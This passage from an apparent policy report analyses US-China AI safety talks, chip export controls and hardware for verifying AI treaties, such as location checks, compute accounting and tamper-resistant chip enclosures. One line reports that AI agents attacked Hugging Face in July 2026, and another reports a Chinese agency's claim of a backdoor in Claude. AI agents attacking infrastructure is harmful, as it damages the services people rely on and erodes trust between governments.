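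Advocates of separate safety talks recommend almost the opposite. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, argues that the talks "must be insulated" from the economic contest. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, wants American officials to walk away if China offers more safety only in exchange for looser chip controls. Sheehan argues that making AI safe requires sustained effort on problems that keep changing, and that a government would work on them half-heartedly if it did so only as a concession.

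Trade and safety overlap more on the American side because Bessent's department helped write the November chip rule. Chinese negotiators therefore discuss AI incidents with an official who shares responsibility for the controls they object to. That makes it easy for a dispute over chips to disrupt the safety talks. It may also help, because Bessent could offer an assurance about future controls that technical specialists could not.

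### The November rule and the Shenzhen meeting

In early September, Xiao had asked both governments to avoid "additional rounds of sanctions or technology restrictions immediately preceding a dialogue". Washington then introduced two new restrictions. In October it ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese companies' AI products, an order China's Commerce Ministry resolutely opposed, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). BIS issued its rule on rented computing power on 16 November, in the month set for the next AI exchange. The rule took effect three days later, on the day set for the leaders' meeting.

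Two Chinese ministries responded on 17 November. The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and promised necessary measures, as Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) records. The commerce ministry hoped to settle the matter through consultation but would take countermeasures if the United States insisted on "going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry did not specify the countermeasures or set a deadline.

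Both ministries also accused Washington of departing from what the two leaders had agreed. This complaint, that Washington did not keep its assurances, may matter more for a future treaty than the complaint about coercion. It is unclear which promise they meant. Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) lists tariffs, coal, rare earths and military communications among the results of the September summit, but no American promise to freeze chip controls. The ministries may have meant the leaders' general commitment to stable relations. If so, Beijing believed it had an assurance that Washington did not think it had given, which is a reason to put future assurances in writing.

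Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen for about an hour and settled very little on AI. Xi told Trump that the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The fuller Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), adds that Trump named super intelligence, along with farm products and energy, as an area for more cooperation. Neither account mentions chips.

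BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC the leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" of minimum. The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of the technology. Bessent had hoped for more, saying on 10 November that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. By early December, neither government appears to have announced that the AI exchange planned for November took place, though officials may have counted conversations in Shenzhen as that exchange.

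China has not carried out its threat so far. About a week after the rule, it extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports that Beijing is waiting to see how Washington enforces the rule and is keeping its options for retaliation open.

These are the minerals that China stopped selling to the United States in December 2024, one day after an earlier set of chip controls. China responded much more mildly to the November 2026 rule, even though the rule covered data centres worldwide. Its response evidently depends on what else is at stake between the two countries at the time, so its restraint this autumn is a poor guide to its response to the next rule.

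### Suspicion on both sides

Chinese commentators have warned that safety talks could become a form of control. Thorbecke cites Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, which suggested that the talks might be another attempt to contain China's technological rise. In a July 2026 speech, Xi called for AI to remain under human control and opposed "overstretching the national security concept". China's foreign ministry used almost the same words against the chip rule in November.

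Xiao (2026) argues in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* that American-led AI rules are widely seen in China as an exclusive system that uses security to justify containment, and that both governments first ask whether a joint proposal would give the other an advantage. Xiao also thinks the two sides understand trust differently. Western negotiators expect rules and transparency to build it gradually, while Chinese diplomats more often treat it as a precondition for cooperation.

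If that is right, chip controls harm the chances of an agreement with China more than the trust game implies, because Beijing would reject even the small first steps that are supposed to restore trust. The incident channel counts against the strongest version of this view, since China accepted it during a dispute over stolen models. Xiao allows for such exceptions and argues that AI's unpredictability makes limited cooperation worthwhile for governments that do not trust each other.

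Chinese state-linked media have an obvious motive to describe safety talks as containment, because doing so strengthens China's bargaining position and excuses delay. But the fear of containment has some basis in what Americans have published, such as McGuire's plan to widen the American lead before negotiating. Xiao also criticizes Beijing, which had not published a clear agenda for the dialogue by September and so had left the United States to propose most of the topics.

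Opinion in China is mixed. Fudan University (2026) judged after the May summit that the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI were promising. China Money Network reported that Zhu Feng, dean of international studies at Nanjing University, called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year's three but did not expect summits to change the American decision to compete with China.

On the American side, these writers argue that nobody could rely on China to keep a deal, though few predict outright that it would break one. Sheehan writes that if Chinese officials claim to be testing for a risk, Americans "can't just take their word for it", and that binding agreements are probably out of reach for now. McGuire, too, counted on Beijing's fear of detection rather than its good faith. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) forecast that future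 engagement would focus on "testing commitments" and limiting risks, while the core conflicts remained unresolved.

Sheehan does not conclude that talks are pointless. In a technical discussion, specialists can usually tell whether the other side has thought seriously about a danger. Knowing this does not guarantee that the other government will act, but it makes that government's actions easier to predict and can stop each side from assuming that the other has abandoned safety to win a race.

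American distrust of China, which stems partly from the accusations of distillation, could block an agreement even if the chip controls had not damaged Chinese trust. Officials who believe that China's government tolerates the theft of American models will hesitate to send it a detailed description of a model's weaknesses. Chinese authorities have raised suspicions too. Xiao reports that the China National Vulnerability Database identified what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, after which Alibaba banned its staff from using the model.

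### What the chronology can show

Chip controls do not prevent all safety talks. China joined talks in Geneva after two rounds of controls, and agreed to the incident channel after two more years of them. It then discussed AI on the day a new rule took effect.

The record is much weaker evidence about deeper agreements. In the trust game, Beijing would accept a low-risk exchange if it saw at least a one-in-six chance of American good faith, but it would accept inspections only if it saw at least a two-in-three chance. Suppose the controls cut Beijing's estimate from 70 to 40 per cent (both figures are invented) without changing the payoffs. Beijing would have accepted both agreements before the controls, but now it would accept only the exchange. Talks would continue as before, and an observer would learn about the damage only when somebody proposed inspections.

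The damage could also be smaller than this. If Beijing's estimate was already only 50 per cent in 2022, inspections were unattainable before BIS wrote its first rule, and a fall to 40 per cent would not have changed that.

So far the two governments have agreed only to things that need very little trust. No published rule requires either side to report incidents through the incident channel, the exchange on testing would involve describing methods without giving access to models, and no public account of the three summits mentions inspections. One would expect this pattern if controls did the most harm to verification, but one would also expect it from any two rivals starting a negotiation.

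The fact that the Shenzhen meeting went ahead doesn't prove much either. The leaders had arranged it in September, and cancelling would have embarrassed Xi, who was hosting 20 other economies there for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The AI exchange due in November is a better test, because officials could postpone it without anyone outside the two governments noticing.

### Other reasons to keep talking

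**The trade truce** gives both governments a reason to avoid a break in relations, regardless of their views on AI. It expires on 10 January 2027, and they are still working on tariff cuts covering about $30 billion of goods on each side. According to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026), Beijing's aim in May was to extend the truce and forestall new tariffs and export controls. On that account, the controls helped bring China into talks because it hoped to prevent more of them. The AI dialogue may therefore be a by-product of the trade talks, as its place inside the trade mechanism suggests. If the truce lapses in January and the AI talks continue, that will be some evidence that they don't depend entirely on the truce.

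Rare earths have given China leverage against American restrictions. In November 2025, when Beijing suspended its new rare-earth rules, Washington paused for a year a BIS rule that had extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. The White House was still trying to restore rare-earth shipments in September 2026. This leverage explains why Washington keeps negotiating, and perhaps why Beijing can be patient about the chip rule. Beijing has also learned that its own restrictions can win relief from American ones. That may make it easier to bring to a meeting, but it has less reason to rely on American promises because it can rely on its control of minerals instead.

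Xi met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told China Money Network that officials in Beijing blame the latest curbs on divisions within the Trump administration. If they believe this, the chip rule will have done little to change their view of Trump but will have made them doubt that a president can hold the American government to a bargain.

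Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". That assurance can last only until Trump's term ends in January 2029, and Congress may weaken it much sooner. William Yang of the International Crisis Group said that Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, were signalling that they would press for stricter chip controls. The Straits Times reports that Xi wants stable relations with Washington before a leadership congress in 2027, so some of China's present restraint may not outlast that event.

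**The AI incidents of 2026** are the only one of these explanations that concerns safety. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were American, and according to Xiao, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain them. An incident like this makes an agreement more valuable to both governments, so they need less trust to reach one. The attack came in July, so it cannot explain why they agreed in May to hold talks. It fits the September agreement better, since Washington proposed a channel for this kind of event.

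If the incidents are the main cause, cooperation should deepen after each serious one, even if BIS keeps adding controls. But an accident involving one country's model and the other's infrastructure could look like an attack, especially to officials who already expect hostility. Whether those officials called their counterparts or retaliated might depend on details of the channel that the two governments have not made public.

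## Chip tracking and the hardware needed for verification

A limit on AI training would need inspectors, unlike the incident channel between Washington and Beijing. Each government would want proof that the other was keeping to the limit, and some of that proof could come from the chips themselves. The United States is already adopting part of the same technology to enforce its export controls.

### How the checks would work

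Suppose two governments agree that nobody will train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, roughly what the most powerful models of 2024 took. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors could check compliance.

Verification would start with a register of chips, made by counting those in declared data centres or recording new ones as they leave the factory. Scher and Thiergart think this is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. A register would miss chips that changed hands secretly before it began.

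Inspectors would then have to confirm that the chips stay where the register puts them. They could visit and install cameras, or they could check remotely. In a remote check, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key, a secret code stored inside it, and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

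distance ≤ speed of light × delay ÷ 2.

If a server in Singapore gets an answer from a chip registered in Johor after 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most

300,000 km/s × 0.002 s ÷ 2 = 300 km away.

Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore. A signal from Singapore would take at least 17 milliseconds to reach a chip there and return, or about 26 through optical fibre, where light travels a third more slowly. A smuggler can add delay but cannot remove it, so network tricks cannot make a distant chip look near. However, the test can easily fail for a chip that is nearby, because a response from Johor over a congested line might take 20 milliseconds, which is too long to prove that the chip is outside China.

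These checks are also imprecise. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the Georgetown research centre CSET that the checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. Central Johor Bahru, in Malaysia, is roughly 16 miles from central Singapore, so a check could place a chip in the wrong country. That hardly matters for catching smugglers, but it would matter under an agreement that set a separate limit for each country.

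The main weakness is that someone could extract the chip's private key and install it in an ordinary computer in Johor, which would answer the server while the chip ran in Shenzhen. A location check also does not identify who is using the chip, so it would not detect a Chinese lab renting a Malaysian data centre.

Inspectors could check what the chips are doing through a method Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The data centre keeps a log of its jobs. At intervals during training, the hardware records and signs a fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes if the weights change. Inspectors pick part of the log, rerun that computation and check whether the fingerprint matches. The operator must then show that the unchecked hours are too few for a forbidden run.

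A site with 1,000 H100s has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. Say the inspectors can account for all but 20,000 of them. A run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million H100-hours at 40 per cent of peak 16-bit speed, so this site alone is well within the limit. But 30 such sites could pool their unchecked hours for a year and have

30 × 12 × 20,000 = 7.2 million.

Scher and Thiergart therefore think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. Rerunning jobs also requires a computing site that both governments trust not to leak the developer's code, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

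The most ambitious method, a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), would enforce the rules as well as check compliance. A FlexHEG is a secure processor attached to an AI chip, inside an enclosure that could destroy the chip if it detected tampering. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared job, or stop the chip from connecting to more chips than the agreement allows.

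Joint testing needs different hardware. Some Nvidia chips can create a sealed environment that runs only code both sides have approved. A foreign institute could test a model there without seeing its weights, and the developer would not see the test questions.

### Which methods are ready

| Method | What it would show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits, counts and cameras | Declared chips are still there | Available now | Needs physical access |
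| Location by signal delay | A chip's rough position | In use, but not secure against a state | Stolen keys |
| Limits on network links | Small groups of chips cannot join a large training run | Needs minor changes to existing equipment | Inspectors must watch the cables |
| Signed logs and repeated jobs | The declared work is real | Years of development | Needs a site both sides trust |
| Sealed testing | Testers examined the right model | Basic versions exist | A state might break in |
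| FlexHEGs | Chips can do only what the rules allow | Under two years for one version, by a 2024 estimate | Tamper protection is unproven |

Scher and Thiergart found in 2024 that most of the verification methods they reviewed needed years of research. Export enforcement has since advanced location checks for chips, and *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports a demonstration on H100s. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that lets customers monitor their chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software.

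The software covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location from signal delays and data about the servers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia has not given a start date for the tracking requirement. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a claim that cloud companies in the region must join the monitoring to become official Nvidia partners.

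Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often replace the missing technology. Two governments willing to admit each other's inspectors could start with chip counts and cameras. If chip controls make a government less willing to admit inspectors, an agreement would depend more on the devices that are furthest from ready.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would legally require chip tracking. Its sponsors introduced it in Congress in May 2025 because, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, BIS has too few staff to trace smuggled chips through many countries and companies.

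The version in Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which the bill's House sponsor offered in June, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-centre chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. The department could choose from several kinds:

- regular audits at the site where the buyer said the chips would be
- regular statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company or another that the department considers reliable
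- location checks by signal delay
- any other method that gives enough confidence that nobody has diverted the chips.

The department could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. It could require companies to report chips that fail a check, and it would have to explain how the rules apply in countries with data privacy or data localisation laws. After a further study of up to two years, it could require stronger mechanisms. None of this would apply to chips in the United States.

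*The Chip Security Act*, by the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, says the bill explicitly forbids back doors and kill switches. The June text is weaker. It says that nothing in the section may be read as directing the department to require a kill switch, or a geofence that stops a chip working outside an approved area. The same clause leaves the department's other enforcement powers in place.

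Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's cosponsors, wants to go further than the bill. He intends to propose a law next year requiring advanced chips to have a licence to operate, verified before they could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A chip that needs an American licence to run is hard to distinguish from one with a kill switch. Foster also says that Nvidia's representatives privately agreed that the Act's tracking was feasible, although an industry association that Nvidia belongs to had called it "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

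The bill is now close to becoming law. A House committee approved a version in March 2026, and by July senators expected to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) from Senator Banks's office. Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed all three. The bills had still not been added on 10 November, when Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) predicted that the allegations about Nvidia's chief executive would help them. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed to add them, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The negotiators had not released the final text by 4 December, so its tracking rules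 may differ from the June version.

The sponsors presented tracking as a way to help partner governments. According to the findings in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), tracking could allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to more countries. But in its cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), Congress's budget office (CBO) expects the Act to increase the number of export licences that BIS denies. Under the June text, the department would only have to make recommendations on looser controls. A Malaysian company would have to accept tracking with no guarantee of more chips in return.

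### The dispute over the H20

Beijing objected to tracking before any law required it. Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China to comply with the 2023 US export limits. Washington halted sales in April 2025 and agreed in July to let them resume. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors (hidden ways for an outsider to access or control a chip) in the H20.

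The regulator did not publish technical evidence with the summons. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and said that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. Much of its case against the chip therefore rested on a bill that was two and a half months old and did not yet apply to that chip.

The same day, Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. On 5 August it published a longer statement under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." It argued that a built-in way to disable chips would help hackers, and opposed such features whether or not a government asked for them.

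Despite the denial, within weeks Chinese officials were reportedly discouraging companies from buying the H20, especially for government work, and Nvidia told some suppliers to stop making parts for it. In September the regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China.

Chinese officials may not have believed the accusation. They wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, and the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had annoyed them in July by saying that Washington wanted Chinese developers to get addicted to American technology. A security review would have been a convenient way to promote Chinese chips or to retaliate for Lutnick's remark.

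The fear of tracking was still reasonable. Two weeks after the summons, news reports revealed that American investigators had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought might end up in China. The trackers were in the packaging and sometimes in the servers themselves, which showed that Washington was willing to hide devices in commercial hardware, though not that the chips had back doors.

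Nvidia's later conduct also makes its assurances harder to rely on. Fleet Intelligence is monitoring software that its users know about, not a back door. But in less than a year it went from optional to mandatory for some foreign customers. A customer who accepted the first version because it was voluntary now has reason to doubt similar promises about the next version.

### Whether a device for catching smugglers could become a neutral inspector

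The case against starting with unilateral enforcement is that foreign governments will come to see the device as a tool of US enforcement. If a chip's location report can make its owner lose a licence, the owner has a reason to prefer chips that don't report. Few buyers outside China can switch yet, because Huawei has almost no chips to spare, but their governments may remember how the device was used when the US proposes it for a treaty.

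CAIS Action Fund makes the opposite prediction about buyers. It argues that BIS must now choose between broad limits, which drive customers to Chinese chips, and generous exports, which allow smuggling, and that location checks would let BIS approve more sales safely. The argument is sound if BIS does approve more sales, but the budget office's forecast of more denials is a reason to doubt that it will.

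A tracking system built for export control would also miss many of the chips a treaty would need to cover. The Act exempts chips in the United States, which has received most of the world's AI computing power since 2022, so China would be very unlikely to accept the Act's register as a check on American AI development. The register would miss Chinese-made chips too.

There are practical arguments that export controls could instead make verification easier. Scher and Thiergart say that work on several verification methods has to begin early, but a government has little reason to pay for treaty equipment before there is a treaty. Smuggling gives Washington and Nvidia a reason to pay now. Both inspections and remote checks also depend on a secure supply chain, which enforcement is supposed to produce. Scher and Thiergart add that export controls keep AI chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments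 must take part.

Records made for enforcement could later help verify a treaty. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, argues that the register of exported chips should be compulsory, partly because treaty inspectors might need it. Rehman also points out that the bill's audits are "periodic", which would let an operator move incriminating equipment before a scheduled visit. Nuclear inspectors visit at short notice to prevent this.

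A large trial would show how often the checks give wrong results. If one compliant chip in 1,000 failed its check each day (a hypothetical rate), a system with 100,000 chips would raise 100 false alarms a day. It is better to discover the error rate in a trial with commercial customers than by falsely accusing a nuclear-armed state.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, support only part of this case. They say the first FlexHEGs may be improvised for particular chips rather than designed to win every government's trust, and that governments may already be using related technology by the time they want an agreement. Adapting that technology would seem cheaper and faster than starting again. But they warn that chip companies rush products to market and design for commercial threats, so the products' security is often too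 weak for a treaty. They think an improvised system would probably not be internationally acceptable in the long term.

On this reasoning, the knowledge gained from enforcement is more useful for a treaty than the devices are. Engineers would learn about network delays, false alarms and attempts to steal keys, and could publish what they learned. Governments would still need new hardware and a new operator, since few would accept BIS or Nvidia as a neutral inspector.

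A government would also have to be surer of American good faith before joining if the devices could switch off its data centres, because misuse of that power could hurt it far more than misuse of location data. Foster's operating licences would therefore do more harm to later agreements than the location checks in the present bill.

Washington could make the trial more neutral at little risk. It could give Malaysia the location reports for chips on its territory, which would meet part of the trade minister's request for records. It could also run the same checks on some data centres in the United States.

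### Designs that do not depend on trusting the maker

Aarne and Petrie suggest several ways for rival governments to rely on the same device. The simplest is to publish the design so that each side's experts can study it, as open projects such as OpenTitan, a design for a security chip, already do. But experts may still miss a subtle flaw. Aarne and Petrie note the long-standing suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two published encryption standards.

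Rivals could also design the device together and make each other justify every choice, so a feature that serves no agreed purpose would attract attention. Aarne and Petrie think this matters most for the protective enclosure, because experts can check software and circuit designs with mathematical methods that do not work as well for physical defences.

If the two sides cannot work together, each could supply its own security processor. Every signal would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A back door in one processor would be of little use without a matching one in the other. Third countries could also trust the device, as long as they did not expect the rivals to collude. Aarne and Petrie think that duplicating parts might raise the extra cost from, say, 5 per cent of the chip's price to 10 per cent. But if either side could make its own processor give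 a wrong answer on command, it could lock the other's chips, which is the kill switch that Beijing says it fears.

Each side could also build the enclosures for its rival's chips, since it would have a strong motive to make them hard to open. Aarne and Petrie would not do this with the security processor, because its maker could use a hidden flaw to restrict the other side's computing.

A good design is no protection if the factory makes something else. Aarne and Petrie want inspectors from both blocs on site, independent tests of every security processor, and random allocation of finished devices so that nobody can steer a faulty batch to a chosen customer. They would also take apart about one device in 1,000. If an attacker slipped in 1,000 altered devices, the chance of catching at least one would be

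1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

A random sample with only a 0.1 per cent chance of including a single altered device would have an over 99 per cent chance of including at least one if 5,000 had been altered. Sampling therefore works against a secret training run, which needs thousands of chips, but is almost useless against the theft of a model, for which one altered device may be enough.

Inspectors can avoid many of these problems by monitoring the equipment around the chips. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the network links between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but a very slow one to everything else. The slow connection is enough for answering users' questions but not for sharing training work with other groups. On their own, 128 H100s would need more than six years to perform 10²⁵ operations. Inspectors would have to examine the cables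 and keep monitoring them, but they would not need to see any code or trust the chip's maker.

| Design | What it guards against | What each side still needs from the other |
|---|---|---|
| Published design | Hidden functions in the plans | Proof that the factory followed the plans |
| Joint design | Unexplained features | Engineers, and reasons for each choice |
| Two security processors | A back door in either one | Working parts, and no deliberate lockouts |
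| Exchanged enclosures | Weak tamper protection | A steady supply of enclosures |
| Joint production checks | Altered devices | Access to factories and random samples |
| Monitoring outside the chip | Flaws in the chip itself | Continuous access to data centres |

American export law could obstruct some of these designs. If American engineers gave Chinese colleagues controlled technology for a security processor, the deemed export rule could require a BIS licence even if they met in California. The regulations generally do not cover technology that anyone can freely obtain, so publishing designs has a legal advantage over collaborating privately. Joint production checks would require Washington to arrange for Chinese inspectors to enter factories making chips that BIS does not allow China to buy.
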